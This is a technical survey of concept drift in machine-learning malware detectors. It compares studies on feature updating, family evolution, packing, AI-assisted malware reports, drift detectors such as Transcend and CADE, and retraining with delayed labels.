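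#### What the experiment says about causes

Chen and colleagues conclude that data-space drift is the dominant cause of decay and that feature-space drift has little or no effect. Their results support the practical conclusion well, since a good feature list can last for years with monthly retraining, but the causal claim should be read more narrowly. In the three-feature example, the variant escaped because its author adopted a new library, which is feature-space drift. The switch also removed a known feature from the malware, which is data-space drift, and a new weight for contacts restored detection. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, that recovery would count towards data-space drift. Their experiment measures what a maintainer gains by updating the feature list, but it can't determine how much of the baseline's decay began with malware authors adopting something new.

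The result also assumes abundant correct labels. In the main test, the model received the true label of every app in its training window, and even with a quarter of the data it would have had at least about 500 newly labelled apps a month. Chen and colleagues describe performance in this setup as an upper bound. With at most 400 labels a month, every method that Herzog and colleagues tested still decayed. Updating the features did help in one of Chen and colleagues' tests, where the detector DroidEvolver retrained on its own predictions instead of true labels.

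Monthly F1 can also hide effects on small groups of files. If a rare family could be detected only with a new feature, the updated model would detect just a handful more files a month, too few to visibly separate two curves on a graph.

### Gains from updating the features as well

Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Fast & Furious*. They argue that malware detection faces feature drift as well as concept drift, and that a maintainer should rebuild the feature extractor (the code that turns a file into a vector) along with the classifier.

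The classifier received apps one at a time, in the order in which they first appeared on VirusTotal. The experiment used two datasets, Drebin (5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps) and a subset of AndroZoo (70,340 malicious and 213,928 benign apps). Each app came with eight or ten lists of words, such as its permissions or API calls. The extractor kept the 100 most common words for each list, so each app became a vector of only 800 or 1,000 numbers. A word's number was higher the more often the word occurred in the app and the fewer other apps contained it.

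When a drift detector monitoring the stream signalled drift, the "update" version kept the old vocabulary and continued training the existing classifier on recent apps. The "retrain" version rebuilt both the vocabulary and the classifier from scratch, using recent apps. Ceschin and colleagues tried four drift detectors (DDM, EDDM, ADWIN and KSWIN) with two classifiers, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) and a linear model. The table gives the retrain version's F1 minus the update version's, in percentage points.

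| Drift detector | Forest, Drebin | Forest, AndroZoo | Linear, Drebin | Linear, AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | +1.8 | +9.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| DDM | +1.4 | −0.9 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| EDDM | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| KSWIN | +2.2 | +1.4 | −0.7 | −5.4 |

A new vocabulary helped in ten of the sixteen comparisons, and the median gain was about 0.4 points. One gain, of 9.2 points, was unusually large, in large part because the update version performed poorly. The same forest with the old vocabulary reached an F1 of 71.8% using KSWIN but only 65.9% using ADWIN. The best results on AndroZoo were 75.1% for retrain and 74.0% for update. On Drebin's apps, they were 89.2% and 88.7%.

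Ceschin and colleagues report much larger improvements, of 22 and 9 points, but these are measured against their own reimplementation of DroidEvolver, so they don't isolate the effect of a new vocabulary. The results also depend on where the stream begins. When they repeated the AndroZoo test from ten starting points, KSWIN with retraining had the highest average F1 for both classifiers, including the linear one, where it had lost 5.4 points in the single run.

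So the two studies disagree less about the numbers than about the conclusions. They also tested rather different things.

| | Chen and colleagues | Ceschin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main Android data | 2015–2021, 10% malware | Drebin's apps, 4% malware; AndroZoo subset, 25% malware |
| Features | 20,000, chosen for usefulness | 800 or 1,000, chosen for frequency |
| When the model changes | Every month | When a drift detector signals |
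| Difference between the versions | The feature list | The feature list and how much old training survives |

The size of the feature list seems to be the most likely reason for the remaining disagreement. About a tenth of Chen and colleagues' original features were still active after seven years. A model that started with 20,000 features still had about 2,100, but at the same rate a list of 100 words would keep about ten, though very common words probably last longer. Chen and colleagues never tested a list shorter than 10,000, so their finding doesn't show that a short vocabulary would have lasted.

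The comparison in *Fast & Furious* also changes two things at once, because its retrain version discards the old apps as well as the old words. Discarding the apps could by itself raise F1 if they had become misleading. Chen and colleagues trained both of their monthly versions on the same apps, so their comparison better isolates the effect of the features.

The choice of dataset may matter too. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) report striking differences in detection performance between two widely used Android datasets that cover the same period.

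Ceschin and colleagues also recorded which words entered and left the vocabulary at each drift signal. Some of the new words came from changes in Android. Others, including `facebook`, `amazonaws` and `sms_received` (the event name an app lists to be notified when a text message arrives), left the AndroZoo vocabulary and returned many times. They attribute this to waves of attacks, such as fake Facebook apps that Google removes and attackers replace, and to a long contest between Google and malware authors over permission to send messages.

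This is plausible, but a vocabulary of the 100 most common words will also fluctuate by chance, because a word near the bottom of the ranking can drop out whenever the sample changes. The vocabulary also came from benign and malicious apps together, so a word may have dropped out because benign apps stopped using it. If features do return in waves, that is a reason to keep old ones such as `sms_received` in the vocabulary, so that the classifier can use them when they reappear.

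### New families and changes within families

Goodware seems to contribute little to the decay. When Ceschin and colleagues trained a random forest on the older half of Drebin's apps and tested it on the newer half, recall was 58%, compared with 86% when they mixed the dates. Precision was 98%, slightly higher than with mixed dates. On AndroZoo, recall fell from 70% to 42%, while precision stayed at about 91%. The old model missed a lot of new malware, but an app it flagged was still about as likely to be malware.

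In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) investigated which malware caused the decay. They used a linear support vector machine with Drebin's features on Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The dataset contained 177 malware families, but most of the malware belonged to a few of them, so the main analysis covered the five largest: Dowgin, Dnotua, Kuguo, Airpush and Revmob.

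Chow and colleagues trained a classifier on the first six months of data. For each later month, they also trained an "oracle" on the same data plus half of that month's apps, then tested both classifiers on the other half. If the oracle did much better, the month contained something that the original training data lacked. They picked the three months in which the oracle's lead grew fastest and checked which families accounted for the extra detections.

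A second oracle that received only the malware from each month performed about as well as the one that also received the goodware, so recent goodware added little. Tests by Haque and colleagues on apps up to 2025 also suggest this, since old models rarely flagged new goodware as malware.

Two families accounted for most of the missed malware. Dnotua was absent from the first six months and became common from the 31st month of testing. Airpush was in the training data from the start, but its later samples differed from the earlier ones. Chow and colleagues added six months of Dnotua samples to the original training data, which improved performance a great deal, though F1 still dropped at some points.

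New malware families don't always bring new features. When the oracle learned to detect the missed Dnotua apps, the weights that rose most were those for the address `googletagmanager.com` (from 0.7 to 41.7) and a call that starts a background service (from 0.6 to 34.0). Both features had weights in the original classifier, so both had occurred in its training data. Neither is suspicious by itself, and 39% of goodware contains the address. Each appears in about 88% of Dnotua apps. As in the three-feature example, the classifier needed different weights for features it already had, which may help explain why Chen and colleagues gained nothing from new lists.

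Chow and colleagues studied changes within malware families by training a classifier for each family on goodware and the family's samples from its first six months, then testing it on the family's later samples.

| Family | Later members detected |
|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% |
| Dnotua | 99% |
| Dowgin | 84% |
| Airpush | 51% |
| Kuguo | 37% |

They read the low rates for Airpush and Kuguo as evidence that these families evolved. Airpush's most important features support this. In the first month, these included a permission to list the phone's accounts, and by months 31 and 52 they included two addresses, `market.android.com` and one belonging to Airpush. Revmob stayed easy to detect because the same two addresses remained its most important features.

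The Kuguo results are harder to interpret. The classifier trained on early Dowgin apps detected 94% of later Kuguo apps, far more than the one trained on Kuguo itself. Later Kuguo apps may have come to resemble Dowgin, but the six months of Kuguo training apps may also have been too few or too unusual to learn from, or antivirus programs may have confused the two families when naming apps. A low detection rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

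The analysis leaves out 172 smaller families and covers only one dataset. If the dataset's collectors picked up an unusual amount of Dnotua in 2017, the apparent drift would partly reflect how they sampled. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this risk and regard finding such biases as one use for their method. In their data, a new family caused much of the decay and changes to existing families also contributed, whereas *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes changes to existing families as the main source of drift.

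#### Families that hardly changed

At the other extreme, Singh and colleagues found negligible drift in 2012 in three Windows malware families, Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient. They compared the instruction pairs in every later sample with those in an early member of its family. The similarity formed flat bands over time, whereas steady drift would have made it fall. The bands suggest that each family had several versions of its code that remained in use throughout.

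Retraining on newer samples also made little difference for three of the four types of classifier tested. Each type was trained once on older samples and once on newer ones, and both versions were tested on the same files. A decision tree scored 99.8% with the older samples and 99.7% with the newer ones, and two other types also changed by less than half a percentage point. A nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 71% to 45% when trained on the newer samples.

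Part of this stability comes from the samples. Of the 1,902 Agent samples, 1,548 have one of just three recorded creation times, all between 21 and 30 December 2008. Singh and colleagues concluded that many were probably the same program, packed repeatedly and then unpacked. Near-copies made within ten days can't show much about drift over five years. Hupigon's similarity was also flat, and it is better evidence because no more than 12 of its 714 samples share a creation time.

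Newer work tracks families over time by comparing the rules that a simple classifier learns for them. In *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026), such a method correctly identified whether drift had occurred in 92% of tests on six families. It made no errors on Agensla and Mokes but erred in 22.5% of tests on DCRat. Unlike similarity scores, the rules also show which features changed. However, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) notes that Jurečková and Jureček used synthetic evolved variants when they compared rules for six families in this way, and success on synthetic variants is a poor guide to how quickly real families change.

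### What packing leaves for a static classifier

Singh and colleagues unpacked their samples before measuring anything, but a static classifier usually receives the packed file. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) studied what a static classifier can still learn from packed files. They assembled 392,168 Windows programs, most of which they had packed themselves with widely used tools, and knew whether each one was malicious and whether it was packed.

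Packing isn't a reliable sign of malware. In a security company's files from 2015 to 2018, about 75% of the malicious programs were packed, but so were up to 50% of the benign ones, since legitimate developers use packers to protect their code. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained a random forest on packed malware and unpacked benign programs, it flagged many packed benign programs as malicious. When they packed the training malware with one set of packers and the benign programs with another, the classifier learned to label programs by the packer used.

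A classifier that treats the use of certain packers as a sign of malware would be very fragile under drift. If a popular legitimate program switched to a packer that only malware had used before, the classifier would probably flag it, even though neither the program's behaviour nor malware had changed.

When both classes used the same packers, the random forest still kept its error rates fairly low, which many researchers would not have expected. Most packers preserve something of the original file, such as headers in the section that stores icons and other resources. These remnants help to separate the classes, though they may have nothing to do with malicious behaviour.

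The traces of a program that survive packing were little help with unfamiliar packers. Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on programs packed with it. It wrongly flagged 44% of benign programs packed with tElock, 47% of those packed with PECompact and 83% of those packed with kkrunchy. In a separate test, a classifier trained on all the packers in the study missed 42% of packed malware collected in the wild. Unfamiliar packers are a practical problem because malware authors often prefer customised packers to standard ones.

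If a new packer leaves remnants of the original program, a maintainer can add packed examples from both classes and retrain. If the packer encrypts the whole program, retraining may not help. Aghakhani and colleagues built such a packer as a test, and the classifier could not separate malicious from benign programs even after training on examples of both, because the only features that still varied came from encrypted data. In the three-feature example, adding a feature made the classifier work when reweighting had failed, but no static feature could have helped here.

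Packing can also distort the labels that researchers use to measure drift. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with the commercial packer Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten antivirus products flagged 564 of the packed programs as malicious. Under a threshold of four or five detections, all 564 harmless programs would enter a dataset as malware. Antivirus products may have improved since 2020, but a change in how often goodware is packed could still look like a change in malware.

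### Has AI-assisted malware sped up the change?

Classifiers could decay faster if language models let malware authors write variants more quickly. The best-documented recent figures come from security companies, which have products to sell. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, Unit 42, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 (3%) appeared on customers' computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

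Unit 42's 405 samples include programs that merely had "ChatGPT" in their filename, so 405 is not a count of AI-written malware. The 3% is based on records from customers' computers from December 2024 to June 2025, so it does not describe 2026.

The evidence on speed comes from FunkSec, a ransomware family that several researchers believe was written partly with a language model. Seven of the 12 samples were FunkSec variants, all built between 1 and 6 January 2025. Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign of AI assistance, but it doesn't compare the pace with that of other ransomware, and a programmer without AI can easily produce a new build every day.

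More builds would not necessarily mean more drift. The seven variants share a codebase and similar methods of evasion. If their static features are also similar, a classifier trained on one may detect the other six. Drebin detected unfamiliar families much better after training on ten samples of each. AI assistance would have to change the features themselves, not just the number of files, to undo that kind of gain.

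Arctic Wolf, another security company, reports that signature-based antivirus products detected no malicious code in 39% of its AI-assisted samples when it collected them. It interprets this as a sign that much of this malware is structurally new. But signatures often miss new files, whoever wrote them, so the figure needs a comparison with conventional malware of the same age. The figure also describes signatures rather than trained classifiers. Unit 42's statement that existing defences caught every sample that reached a customer doesn't isolate classifiers either, because those defences include running files in a sandbox and monitoring their behaviour.

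Neither company measured an effect on concept drift. A direct test would be to train a static classifier on files up to some date, then compare how well it detects AI-assisted and conventional malware from the same later months, at the same false positive rate. The hard part would be sorting the malware into the two groups, since a finished program seldom contains reliable evidence of whether its author used AI.

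## Detecting drift before the true labels arrive

A rising error rate is the surest sign that a classifier is decaying, but nobody can calculate it without true labels, which can take weeks to arrive. A drift detector is a method that flags samples or periods that no longer resemble the training data, and its purpose is to give an earlier warning. Different detectors address different questions:

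- Has the population of files changed?
- Is this file unlike the training data?
- Is the classifier's verdict on this file likely to be wrong?

These questions can have different answers. Suppose a classifier has learned that apps that send text messages and read contacts are usually malicious, and consider three hypothetical events.

| Event | Population changed? | File unlike the training data? | Verdict wrong? |
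|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle games rise from 5% to 20% of new apps, and all of them resemble puzzle games in the training data | Yes | No | No |
| A single trojan arrives, built with an unfamiliar programming framework, but it still sends messages and reads contacts | No | Yes | No |
| A single spyware app arrives with exactly the same features as a benign address book | No | No | Yes |

An alarm about the games would lead the maintainer to retrain a classifier that is working well. An alarm about the trojan might be worth an analyst's time, since more malware may soon use the same framework, but the classifier already labels the trojan correctly. The classifier fails only on the spyware, and a detector that receives only the feature vector can't flag the spyware without also flagging the address book.

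### Detectors that monitor a stream

The four drift detectors that Ceschin and colleagues used in *Fast & Furious* come from general machine learning. The encyclopedia article *Concept drift* divides them into two pairs. One pair, DDM and EDDM, monitors the classifier's errors. DDM tracks the error rate, while EDDM tracks the average distance between errors. If that distance falls from 50 files to 20, EDDM can signal drift. Both detectors need true labels soon after the files arrive, which makes them a poor fit for malware.

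ADWIN and KSWIN keep a window of recent data and test whether its newer part differs from its older part. KSWIN uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the older files are smaller than 100 kilobytes but 55% of the newer ones are, the gap at that size is 25 percentage points.

This pair needs labels when it monitors the classifier's errors, as DDM does. It can monitor file sizes or classifier scores without labels, but then it can only detect a change in the population, such as the rush of puzzle games.

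Another way to detect drift without labels is to group files into clusters and monitor how well separated the clusters are. Mishra and Stamp did this in 2025 with successive batches of Android apps and used the measured separation to decide when to retrain.

### Transcend and Transcendent

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) leaves the classifier unchanged and accepts or rejects its verdict on each new file. An analyst can then examine the files whose verdicts were rejected. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) works out the theory behind the method and presents a version called Transcendent that needs less computation.

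Both versions start with a nonconformity measure, a function that scores how different a new file is from a set of earlier examples. The choice of measure depends on the classifier. For one that assigns files to the class with the nearest centre, it can be the distance to that centre. For a random forest, it can be the share of trees that disagree with the verdict. For a linear model like Drebin, Barbero and colleagues used closeness to the decision boundary, so files that barely fell into a class count as its least typical members.

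The next step turns this score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of calibration examples, which are labelled files that the maintainer held out when training the model. The p-value is the share of calibration examples in the predicted class that are at least as dissimilar as the new file:

p = (calibration examples of the class with an equal or higher score) / (all calibration examples of the class)

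Suppose the classifier labels an app as malware and the maintainer has 100 calibration examples of malware. If 3 of them are at least as dissimilar to the class as the new app is, p = 3/100 = 0.03, and the app would be very unusual for malware. If 60 are, p = 0.60, and the app would look ordinary.

Even without drift, about 3% of malware will have a p-value of 0.03 or lower, because some members of any class must rank last. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that the verdict has a 3% chance of being right.

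Transcend derives two quantities from the p-values. Credibility is the p-value for the predicted class, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. The app above has a credibility of 0.03, its p-value for malware. If its p-value for goodware is 0.01, its confidence is 0.99. Malware is clearly the better fit, but still a bad one. One would expect this combination from a new kind of file, and a classifier's ordinary probability output can hide it because that output only compares the known classes with each other.

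Finally, the maintainer chooses a rejection threshold for each class using calibration examples, whose true labels are known. The method rejects the verdict on the example app if the malware threshold is 0.05 and accepts it if the threshold is 0.02. Barbero and colleagues looked for the pair of thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the accepted verdicts while rejecting less than 15% of files. They tried random pairs instead of every pair on a fine grid, which reduced the number of trials from about 1.3 million to 10,000 with almost no loss of accuracy.

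Barbero and colleagues saved far more time on the calibration scores. The original method removes one training file, retrains the classifier, scores the removed file, and repeats this for every file in the training set. They compared this method with three alternatives on a year of Android apps, where a single training run took about ten minutes.

| Version | Source of the calibration scores | Computing time |
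|---|---|---|
| Original | One retraining for every training app | 1.9 CPU years (estimated) |
| Approximate | Ten retrainings, each leaving out a tenth of the apps | 46 CPU hours |
| Inductive | One training run and one held-out calibration set | 11.5 CPU hours |
| Cross-conformal | Ten models, each with its own calibration set, which vote on whether to accept a verdict | About 36 CPU hours |

The inductive version needs the least computation, but its results depend on which files are in the calibration set. Reducing the computation doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. In a test on Windows files, using a sample small enough for the original method to process, the accepted verdicts had an AUT of 0.97 with the original and between 0.94 and 1.00 with the other three.

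#### How many files it rejects

The original *Transcend* experiments covered Android malware detection and the sorting of Windows malware into families. Barbero and colleagues report that the method consistently identified drifting files and did much better than a threshold on the classifier's probabilities. However, the Android test simulated drift by joining two separate collections, Drebin and Marvin. The feature distributions of training and test malware differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 697 in that test, compared with an average of 190 in the newer apps that Barbero and colleagues took from a single archive. The Android test was therefore probably too easy, because a detector could pick up differences between the collections as well as changes over time.

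Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on the next four years without retraining. The data contained 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps. Without rejection, the AUT was between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on the version. On accepted verdicts, it was 0.83 for the approximate version, 0.76 for the inductive one and 0.95 for the cross-conformal one. Adding a confidence threshold raised the inductive version to 0.89 and made little difference to the other two.

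The drawback was that the method rejected a larger share of apps each year, starting near the 15% used in calibration. Over the whole test, it rejected an average of about 26 apps a day. Barbero and colleagues compare this workload with an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. This comparison understates the labor the method requires, because the test data contain only about 130 apps a day. At the overall rejection rate of roughly a fifth, a service that receives 10,000 files a day would have to examine 2,000 of them.

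A maintainer can choose a lower rejection rate and accept more errors. Barbero and colleagues searched for thresholds that rejected as few apps as possible while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more in calibration. With those thresholds, rejections stayed below 10% throughout the test, but F1 on the accepted verdicts fell further as the apps got newer.

They also recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the classifier is degrading. Tracking the rate extends a check on individual files to the whole population, and it requires no labels after the initial calibration.

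### CADE

A nonconformity measure is only useful if it measures dissimilarity well. When files are represented as vectors with thousands of positions, most of them zero, ordinary distances are a poor guide to which files are related. In *CADE* (2021), Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to produce a better distance.

The network is an autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder compresses a file's vector into a few numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from them. For Drebin's features, the encoder reduced 1,340 numbers to 7. Ordinary autoencoders ignore labels, but CADE's is contrastive, meaning that it also learns from pairs of labelled files. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over files and pairs:

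‖x − x̂‖² + λ [(1 − y) d² + y max(0, m − d)²]

The first term is the error in rebuilding x as x̂. In the second, d is the distance between the compressed versions of two files, and y is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. This term penalizes two files of the same class for being far apart and two files of different classes for being closer than a margin m. Yang and colleagues set m to 10 and λ, the weight of the second term, to 0.1. After training, each class forms a tight group.

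CADE then averages the compressed vectors of each class to find its centre, or centroid, and measures how far a new file is from it. Some classes are more spread out than others, so the score takes the usual distances in each class into account:

A = |d − d̃| / MAD, where MAD = 1.4826 × median of |d_j − d̃|

Here d is the new file's distance from a class's centroid, the d_j are the distances of that class's training files from the centroid, and d̃ is their median. MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme files can't distort much. CADE calculates A for every class and flags the file if the lowest value is above 3.5.

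Suppose five training files in one class lie at distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 from their centroid. The median distance is 1.0. The absolute deviations from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and their median is 0.2, so MAD = 1.4826 × 0.2 ≈ 0.297. A new file at distance 2.5 scores (2.5 − 1.0) / 0.297 ≈ 5.1. CADE flags the file unless its score for another class is below 3.5.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, CADE can flag a file for being too close to the class centroid. A file exactly at the centroid would score 1.0 / 0.297 ≈ 3.4, just below the cut-off, and would exceed it if the class had slightly less spread.

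#### Explaining a flagged file

CADE also looks for the features that separate each flagged file from the nearest class. It replaces some of the file's feature values with those of the training file closest to that class's centroid, using optimisation to search for a small set of features whose replacement brings the flagged file as close to the centroid as possible.

Yang and colleagues withheld the Android family FakeDoc from training. For one FakeDoc app, the nearest known family was GingerMaster, and CADE selected 42 features to explain the difference. Many concerned reading, writing and sending text messages, which fits published descriptions of FakeDoc as malware that signs its victims up for premium services. Across all FakeDoc samples, replacing an average of 45 features reduced the mean distance to the centroid from 5.4 to 0.07, and about 98% of the altered vectors no longer counted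 as drifting. On a dataset of network attacks, only 1.4% of the altered vectors no longer counted as drifting, so the explanations can be much less complete on other data.

#### Tests on new families

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on eight families from the Drebin dataset, 3,317 samples in all. They withheld one family at a time and checked whether CADE could pick out its members among later samples of the other seven. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend and 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder. F1 here measures how well a method finds the withheld family, not how well it separates malware from goodware.

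Barbero and colleagues object that the comparison used an arbitrary nonconformity measure and left out Transcend's calibrated thresholds. The test therefore shows that CADE's learned distance is better than one simple alternative, but it is weaker evidence of how Transcend performs when run as designed.

CADE did worst when FakeInstaller was the withheld family. An analyst working down CADE's list until they had found every FakeInstaller sample would also have examined many samples of GingerMaster and Plankton, which lowered precision to 82%. The test counts these as false alarms because their families were in the training data. But they looked very different from the few early samples of those families that CADE was trained on, so an analyst might well have wanted to see them.

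The same thing happened with Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon. Yang and colleagues trained CADE on the largest 5, 10 or 15 families and tested it on the following month's files, which came from more than 150 families absent from the training data. F1 was 0.97 with 5 training families, 0.95 with 10 and 0.87 with 15. As the number of training families grew, so did the number of later variants that were further from their own family than some new families were.

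CADE also depends on clean training labels, and Yang and colleagues did not test it against malware that someone had designed to avoid it.

### Comparing the rules of successive classifiers

A maintainer can also train a simple classifier for each period and check how much its rules change, rather than examining files. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp tried this on the six largest families of Windows malware in EMBER2024: Berbew, Wacatac, Expiro, Cosmu, XMRig and Upatre. These samples had evolved in the wild, whereas Jurečková and Jureček's earlier work on rules used synthetic variants.

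For each time window, they trained a decision tree with at most six levels on 10 of the dataset's 2,568 features. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if the section entropy is above this value and the file imports from that group of libraries, it is Expiro". They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the rules and compared these contributions between neighbouring windows. If the rules for Expiro used entropy in one window and imports in the next, the contributions would correlate weakly.

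Kalný and colleagues tried to predict whether accuracy would change in the following window. They measured success with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always move in opposite directions.

| Trees trained to separate | Windows | Best average correlation with the change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two malware families | Two months | 0.42 |
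| A family and goodware | Two months | −0.22 |
| A family and goodware | Two weeks | 0.11 |
| Two malware families | Variable, based on bursts of activity | 0.09 |

Only the first setting gave positive results for all six families, and even there they ranged from 0.09 for Cosmu to 0.81 for Expiro. The −0.22 comes from a measure of distance between rule sets, which should fall as accuracy rises, so a negative value isn't a failure in itself. With goodware as the opposing class, the same distance measure gave 0.80 for Wacatac and −0.85 for Cosmu, so a large change in the rules preceded better accuracy for one family and worse accuracy for the other. A maintainer could not use such a signal without knowing in advance whether a large change meant better or worse accuracy. Accuracy for four of the six families also stayed around 98%, which left few drops to predict.

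Even the 0.42 needs some caution. EMBER2024 covers a little over a year, so two-month windows provide only a handful of transitions per family, and correlations from so few points vary a lot by chance. It is also the best result from the several measures that Kalný and colleagues tried, so it is probably somewhat too high.

Kalný and colleagues compared their method with Transcendent's rejection rate, whose average correlation was 0.23 for the inductive version and −0.08 for the cross-conformal version. The comparison is hard to interpret because, if drift lowers accuracy, rule similarity should correlate positively with accuracy and rejection rate negatively, yet they count positive correlations as successes for both. Unless they reversed one of the measures first, one of the two results has the wrong sign.

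The method also needs labels for the latest window to train a tree on it, so at best it gives early warning about the next window. Its advantage is that an analyst can read the rules and see what changed. But it did badly at separating malware from goodware, which is usually the task in real products.

### Are the flagged files the ones the classifier gets wrong?

Judging a drift detector requires both the share of flagged files that the classifier got wrong and the share of the classifier's errors that the detector flagged. If a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 files and a detector flags 200 files, including 80 of the errors, then 40% of the flagged files were misclassified and the detector caught 80% of the errors. The main studies of Transcendent and CADE report neither figure directly.

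Barbero and colleagues report that F1 on the rejected apps was zero in every month for the approximate and inductive versions of their rejection method, and conclude that the classifier would have misclassified all of those apps. This doesn't follow, because F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose the rejected apps are 100 malicious apps that the classifier missed and 100 benign apps that it labelled correctly. F1 is zero because there are no true positives, but half of the labels were right.

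The apps actually rejected may well have looked like that. Malware made up about a tenth of the apps and Transcendent rejected about a fifth, so roughly half of the rejected apps, or more, must have been goodware. The zero does mean that the two versions never rejected malware that the classifier had caught. Together with the large rise in F1 on the accepted verdicts, that is good evidence that the rejected apps included much of the missed malware, along with an unknown amount of correctly labelled goodware.

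The advantage over plain probabilities is less certain. When Barbero and colleagues put thresholds on the classifier's probabilities instead, AUT on the accepted verdicts was only 0.39 to 0.53, and F1 on the rejected ones was above 0.4. This gap is puzzling for a single linear classifier, because credibility and probability both rise with distance from the decision boundary, so a suitable threshold on either one could reject almost the same apps. Without any rejection, the inductive version's AUT was 0.440 in one test and 0.405 in the other, which suggests that the underlying classifiers were not identical. Some of the gap probably comes from how Barbero and colleagues calculated the probabilities and chose the thresholds.

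Drebin's nonconformity measure is closeness to the decision boundary, so it also can't catch confident mistakes. A malicious app that falls far from the boundary on the benign side looks like a very typical benign app, and Transcendent accepts it.

A poor set of comparison examples can make rejection harmful. DroidEvolver uses a score much like credibility but compares each new app with a small buffer of earlier ones. Barbero and colleagues tested it and found that, in every period, it rejected more correct verdicts than it kept. They suspect the buffer was too small to represent the wider population.

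CADE's tests on withheld families don't show whether it flags the files that a malware detector would get wrong. When CADE flags a file from a new family, the tests count that as a success even if a detector would have caught the file, and a detector may well catch a new trojan that sends premium messages as the old ones did. Herzog and colleagues' results on newer apps favour Transcendent over CADE, which gave no warning of many errors.

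One possible reason is that CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier it monitors. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024), since retitled *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), makes this criticism. The distance would be large for a file that differs from the training data in ways the classifier ignores, and small for a file that closely matches the data except in the few features that determine the verdict, which is the opposite of what an analyst looking for errors needs.

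Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, recommend using the classifier's own uncertainty to choose which files analysts should label. The warning is then based on the same features as the classifier's verdict, but it still misses spyware whose features match those of a benign address book app.

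## Retraining with newly labelled samples

Retraining a classifier on recent, correctly labelled files can restore much of the accuracy it has lost to drift. In Kan and colleagues' four-year test on Android apps, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 without updates and 0.79 when they retrained it every month on all the apps that had arrived so far. That took 201,490 labels, about 4,200 a month. Researchers studying retraining often try to get close to this result with fewer labels or fewer rounds of training.

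### The retraining loop and its delays

Retraining is a loop of six steps. Each one makes the training data older by the time the new model reaches users.

| Step | What the maintainer does | What delays it | What the delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathers new files and extracts their features | Computing time, and files that arrive late | New malware spreads before the maintainer has an example |
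| Select | Chooses which files to label | Waiting for enough files to compare | The chosen files get older |
| Label | Obtains a verdict on each chosen file | Analysts' time, and antivirus products that change their verdicts | Either old training data or wrong labels |
| Train | Fits a new model or updates the old one | The amount of stored data | Fewer updates |
| Test | Compares the new model with the old one on labelled files that neither has trained on | A shortage of recent labelled files | Files held back for the test can't improve the model |
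| Deploy | Sends the new model to users | Gradual release, and computers that are offline | Users keep the old model's errors |

Even collecting data for retraining can be slow. Pendlebury and colleagues estimated that extracting features from AndroZoo's 8.5 million apps could take three powerful servers up to three years, at a rate of about 7,800 apps a day. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) reports that VirusTotal receives more than a million new files a day.

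Labelling is usually the hardest step to speed up. Pendlebury and colleagues use a figure of one year for antivirus verdicts to settle, which comes from a 2016 study by Miller and colleagues. A maintainer who waits that long gets reliable labels, but the model is always a year behind. Kan and colleagues' results show roughly how much this delay can reduce performance. Drebin's AUT fell from 0.75 in the first three months after training to 0.50 in months 13 to 15.

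A maintainer who retrains before labels settle will label some new malware as goodware, and the next model will learn to accept similar files. A compromise is to train on provisional labels and correct them at later retrainings. Paying analysts to label files avoids the wait but limits the number of labels. Miller and colleagues estimate that an average company can review 80 files a day. At that rate, labelling 50 files takes less than a day, but labelling all 4,200 apps that arrived each month in Kan and colleagues' data would take about 52 days.

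Most published experiments leave out labelling delays. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, for example, Chen, Ding and Wagner simulated the analyst by looking up the VirusTotal verdict for each chosen app years after it appeared. Their model received that label in time for the following month's test. Such results are a best case for a maintainer whose labels arrive late or change.

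### How much old data to keep

A sliding window keeps only the latest files, such as those from the last three months, while an expanding window keeps everything. With 4,000 labelled files a month, a three-month window always holds 12,000 files, a third of them from the newest month. After five years, an expanding window holds 240,000, and the newest month makes up less than 2%. Unless the maintainer gives recent files more weight, a model trained on the expanding window will mostly fit old ones.

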